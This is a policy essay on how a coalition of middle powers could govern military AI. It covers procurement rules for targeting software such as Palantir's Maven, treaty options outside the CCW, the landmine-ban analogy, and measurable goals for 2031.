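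Domestic law is more useful, at least inside the coalition. Pearson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts defence, so national governments have to set most of the rules for their own armies. They can change their purchasing rules without a treaty or an ally's consent. According to Afina, states in the 2025 regional consultations reported new defence AI policies and good practices in procurement and legal review, though these were their own accounts. The coalition has less to offer sympathetic legislators in Washington. Congress could write a 1% dud rate into an export law, but the Pathways contain no comparable number.

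Customary law is the least promising of the five. Outsiders can rarely see an army limiting its use of software, so a general practice would be difficult to prove. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the supporters of new rules midway through the November CCW conference. These calls for a treaty do not help, because a state that asks for new law may be conceding that custom does not yet supply it. Austria and Pakistan, however, think the laws of war already require human control.

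### A European army buys an American targeting system

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, during disputes with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Janes reports that the software helps with targeting as well as intelligence and planning. NATO bought it without competing bids in six months, making it one of the quickest purchases in the alliance's history (Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*).

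Suppose a European army wants a similar system for its own brigades. Its government has endorsed the Pathways and turned two of their recommendations into firm rules. No targeting software may enter service without testing records, and a named officer must approve every target.

The army has most influence before it signs the contract. It can demand:

- test results from its own terrain and sensors, with a list of the uses for which the system passed;
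- a log of every recommendation, the data behind it and the officer who accepted or rejected it;
- notice of each update, time to test it and a way to return to the previous version;
- training for operators before they use the system, and access to the evidence after an accident.

Most of this follows from the REAIM text, which also suggests appointing a national official for responsible AI who could check the contract. A supplier has more reason to agree if it has competitors. *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*, from the alliance's communications agency (NCIA), describes a better process than the one for Maven. Anduril, Palantir and Athea must each run their software in NATO environments and on realistic missions before they make final offers, and NATO will then choose one. A bidder that withheld its test results would risk losing the contract.

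The rule about a named officer is also technically feasible. Palantir's representatives told Janes in May 2026 that a person can approve a target and the software can then connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that a human remains involved but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", so the customer decides much of what the human does. But the officer named in the log also needs time to think. If the system sends her 80 targets an hour, she has 45 seconds for each, so the army would need to limit the rate.

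The army can refuse to buy the software, to connect it to its guns, or to use it for anything it has not tested. In April 2026 Germany's armed forces ruled out Palantir for their military cloud and AI project and began examining European alternatives, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026). Britain, which has also endorsed the Pathways, signed a three-year agreement with Palantir worth £240.6 million. The first performance indicators listed in the public notice, the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, are the platform's availability and technical support. These indicators mainly protect the ministry against losing the service, though rules on testing or human approval may appear elsewhere in the contract.

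The army's position weakens once it relies on the system. Ariga reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for the newest AI models to reach American forces within 30 days of public release. Suppose the supplier updates its software every month and the European army needs two months to test each version. By the time the army approves one, the Americans are two versions ahead. If the older software can no longer read American data, the army must either install a version it has not tested or leave the shared network.

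The army's rules also do not cover how its allies find targets. An American unit might send it the coordinates of a command post that American software identified. The European officer can ask for a photograph or a second source, and refuse to fire if nothing arrives. But the Americans can still strike the building themselves, so her refusal keeps her army within its rules but does not protect the people inside.

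It is difficult for a buyer to threaten to leave a supplier when it has no alternative. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, said that Palantir currently has "no real competitor" able to deliver as quickly, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. NATO has already installed Palantir's Maven at command centres in the Netherlands and Belgium. German officers posted there will presumably work with it, whatever Germany buys for its own forces.

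*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Before buying, an army would ask whether its mission could continue if the supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The army would also keep its own rules in a separate software layer that it controlled. The supplier's model could recommend a target, but the layer would block the recommendation unless a named officer had approved it and the army had tested the model for that use. Allies could share this layer while using different models. The layer would make suppliers easier to replace and prevent an update from quietly removing the human approval step. But it couldn't assess the quality of the recommendation, and the army would still need a second supplier.

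### Three courses for the coalition

Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to keep REAIM going as a source of practical guidance and training, and not to worry about how much the United States and China take part. They argue that armies mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, but now work under patchy policies and have little chance to learn from one another. The 2025 consultations give an idea of what REAIM could offer. At each one, participants worked through a fictional scenario and ranked the assurances they would want from suppliers of electronic warfare systems, reconnaissance swarms and decision-support software. An army with few AI specialists could use such a list when negotiating contracts.

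This plan would cost little and would suit countries that cannot test complex systems alone, but nobody would have to use the guidance. RSIS (2026) also doubted whether there would be another summit, and argued that any future one would need to do more than produce documents. Hiebert suggests that the middle powers write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. That might save time later, but the code could be obsolete by then if no army has tried it out.

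Ariga would put the conditions into the supply chain instead. In Ariga's view, governments that want to field AI quickly and governments that want safeguards meet in separate forums and don't address each other's concerns. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other inputs for AI, could bring them together. Its members would agree on common requirements for testing, records and incident reports, and a system would have to meet them to qualify for purchase, joint projects or shared computing power. Members would also set standards for data, because one ally's badly kept dataset could corrupt a model that all of them use.

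The plan is right that the United States needs its partners, but they would have to be willing to use that advantage. South Korea, for example, would have to threaten to delay chip supplies to the country that helps defend it against North Korea. The American strategy also treats many existing checks as obstacles, so Washington would probably resist new ones in an initiative it leads.

Buyers could start more easily without Pax Silica. If Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea put the same testing clauses in their contracts, a company could prepare one set of records for all of them and would risk losing several customers by refusing. NATO might help too, as *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes its review board's work on a certification standard for responsible AI and new standardisation agreements on aerial and ground robots. But NATO works by consensus, so the United States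 could block a standard it disliked, while a smaller group of buyers could adopt one without US approval.

Wan and colleagues prefer a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as in the Oslo process. They expect its standards to spread even if the largest military powers do not join at first. Many campaigners are also losing patience with the CCW. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the November mandate "an empty agreement", Løvold reports. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each moved elsewhere after one failed attempt in the CCW, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two conference cycles. That campaign has now been through a third cycle.

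The obvious group to begin is the seven states that, according to Bot Mutiny, wanted a treaty within a year. Only four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, have also endorsed the Pathways, and none of the seven is a leading producer of military AI. The position of the larger European powers is unclear. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian report, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted being bound. But France and Germany had joined the October call for negotiations, so they may want talks without having decided to accept strict rules.

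The coalition can pursue more than one of these courses at once. An army can add testing clauses to a contract while its diplomats negotiate a treaty, and both would benefit from what armies learn at REAIM. But a treaty would require much more from its members, and its supporters are counting on military AI being similar enough to landmines for the same method to work.

### How far autonomous weapons resemble landmines

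Governments can count, store and destroy mines, but autonomy comes from software, which an army can add to a drone with an update. The same program may also have several uses. Software that recognises lorries can direct an aid convoy or an attack, so banning it would make little sense, and negotiators would have to regulate how armies use it.

Mines also gave campaigners visible evidence for decades after each war. Amputees spoke at conferences, and farmers could point to fields they were unable to use. An autonomous drone that hits the wrong person leaves much the same wreckage as one with a human pilot. Kamnerdrat (2026) argues in *From Landmines to Algorithms* that opponents can dismiss the campaign against autonomous weapons as futuristic because it warns mainly about future harm. Such a campaign can still succeed, as governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had fielded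 them, but they saw little military need for those weapons.

The largest difference between mines and AI is probably that AI's military value is growing. The United States was already losing interest in mines by the 1990s, while autonomous drones are becoming more useful as enemies get better at jamming radio links. A campaign against these drones therefore faces a stronger military argument every year.

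Kamnerdrat adds two political differences. France and Britain broke with the United States over mines, but no permanent member of the Security Council has yet abandoned the CCW over autonomous weapons. France supported negotiations in October but wanted them held within the CCW. The campaign is also divided. Some academics wanted to discuss arms races and global security, but the campaign's leaders pressed them to focus on protecting civilians, which they thought would move people more.

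In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against calling these weapons unlawful because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Opponents can easily reply that a machine able to tell them apart would be acceptable. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, arguing that a machine that kills a person without any human deciding to do so treats that person as an object, however accurately it aims.

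The dignity argument does not weaken as the technology improves, but it may not persuade an officer who already fires artillery at people he cannot see. He could reasonably ask why killing with a shell respects human dignity more than killing with a drone that can recognise a soldier trying to surrender. Supporters can answer that a person decided to fire the shell at those people, though the difference shrinks when an officer approves a target in a few seconds.

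Campaigners could also ask for a treaty duty to keep human control, which fits software better than a ban on a category of weapon. The treaty could, for example, require a commander to set the area, duration and type of target for each attack. This would avoid arguments over which machines count as autonomous weapons. But the meaning of "control" is easier to stretch than that of "never use". The landmine ban was simple enough that a soldier could understand it and a journalist could notice a breach.

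A narrow ban could restore some of that clarity. Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. An anti-personnel mine is in effect a primitive version of such a weapon, because it attacks whoever sets it off without anyone choosing that person. Governments banned these mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Under a similar rule for AI, a ship could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a drone could still search for radars. Armies could also keep software for planning and intelligence. The dignity argument would apply directly to such a ban, since it concerns people rather than machines.

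A ban on autonomous weapons that target people answers the objection about AI's many uses better than the one about its military value. In Ukraine, both armies already attack individual soldiers with drones, usually flown by human pilots, and both would gain from drones that could finish an attack after losing contact. The ban would also have a gap, because a drone that attacks a truck will kill the people inside, and an army could claim that its drone targets rifles, not the soldiers carrying them. American negotiators tried something similar in 1997 when they wanted to count an anti-personnel mine as part of the anti-tank mine beside it. The drafters would have to close that gap in the text, because an inspector could not tell what a drone targets by looking at it.

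Investigators could still find some evidence by examining the memory of captured drones, or by looking for attacks on people in places where jamming had cut all radio links. That might be enough to accuse a government publicly, but it would seldom prove the case if the government denied it. The landmine analogy therefore supports a narrow treaty that creates a stigma. It gives little reason to expect a treaty that leads countries to destroy their stockpiles, as many did under the landmine ban.

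### The costs of going ahead

Horowitz and Kahn worry that negotiations on binding rules will lose touch with what armies do. The risk grows if the armies with the most experience stay away. Ukraine knows more than almost any other country about how drones behave under jamming, but while it is at war it is unlikely to join a ban on a weapon it may need. Negotiators could still ask its officers for evidence. Without it, they might set a time limit that is pointless in one kind of operation and impossible to meet in another.

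Members of the coalition could also lose influence over their allies. If a Dutch headquarters needs an hour to check a target and an American one needs a minute, American planners may stop sending targets to the Dutch. The strikes would continue with less scrutiny. A treaty might make this worse by preventing some allied officers from working with autonomous weapons, unless it included an exception like Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, which allows members to conduct joint operations with non-members. But such an exception would reduce the pressure on the United States.

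Caution can also help an army, because tests can reveal before a battle that a system fails in snow or mistakes an ally's vehicles for the enemy's. It puts an army at a disadvantage mainly when checks take more time than the army has during a battle. Governments can reduce this disadvantage by testing systems in peacetime and agreeing in advance which small updates need only a quick check.

A new forum would also compete with existing ones for attention. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI. Sweijs was not a neutral observer, since he advised the secretariat of the global commission behind one of the main proposals, but the field is crowded. Small foreign ministries cannot send specialists to every meeting. Afina found that states wanted REAIM to avoid duplicating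 UN work, and a treaty process begun before 2028 would run alongside the CCW talks. Governments that dislike strict rules could then say in each forum that they preferred another.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because armies are choosing suppliers and writing doctrine now, and both will be harder to change once operations are built around them. The November mandate does not require a recommendation on the instrument's legal form until 2028. A group of states could use that time to draft a narrow treaty informally, then open negotiations if the CCW failed again. This would give France and Germany less reason to complain that the group had abandoned the UN, and would show Russia that blocking the talks in Geneva might not stop negotiations elsewhere.

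### What would count as success by 2031

Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms spread more easily when states can adopt, verify and enforce them. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which a government supports a norm for its reputation without changing its behaviour. The coalition should therefore look for results that outsiders can check and that cost someone something. Within five years, reasonable signs of success would be:

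- at least ten endorsing states publish contract rules that require testing records, logs and a named person who approves targets;
- one of them delays an update or rejects a system it wanted because the supplier failed to meet those rules;
- a large American supplier offers the same records to all its customers, including the Pentagon;
- an endorsing state investigates a mistaken strike and publishes what its logs show about the software's part in it;
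- at least 50 states conclude a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and one of the major arms producers joins.

The figures are judgments, but they are achievable. Ten buyers would be less than a quarter of the current endorsers. Fifty states would be about half of those that backed a binding instrument in November, and the landmine and cluster munition bans both began with more than fifty. Including a producer matters more than the total number of members, because France or South Korea would have to give up weapons it could build and sell, whereas many other members would have none to give up.

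The best evidence that the coalition had influenced a great power would be a change in what American companies sell. The Pentagon might accept better records simply because they came with the product, without endorsing anything. The coalition has no similar way to influence the Chinese or Russian armed forces, which rely much less on suppliers that sell to its members. The most it could achieve with China and Russia by 2031 is probably that they have to deny that their drones choose which people to kill.
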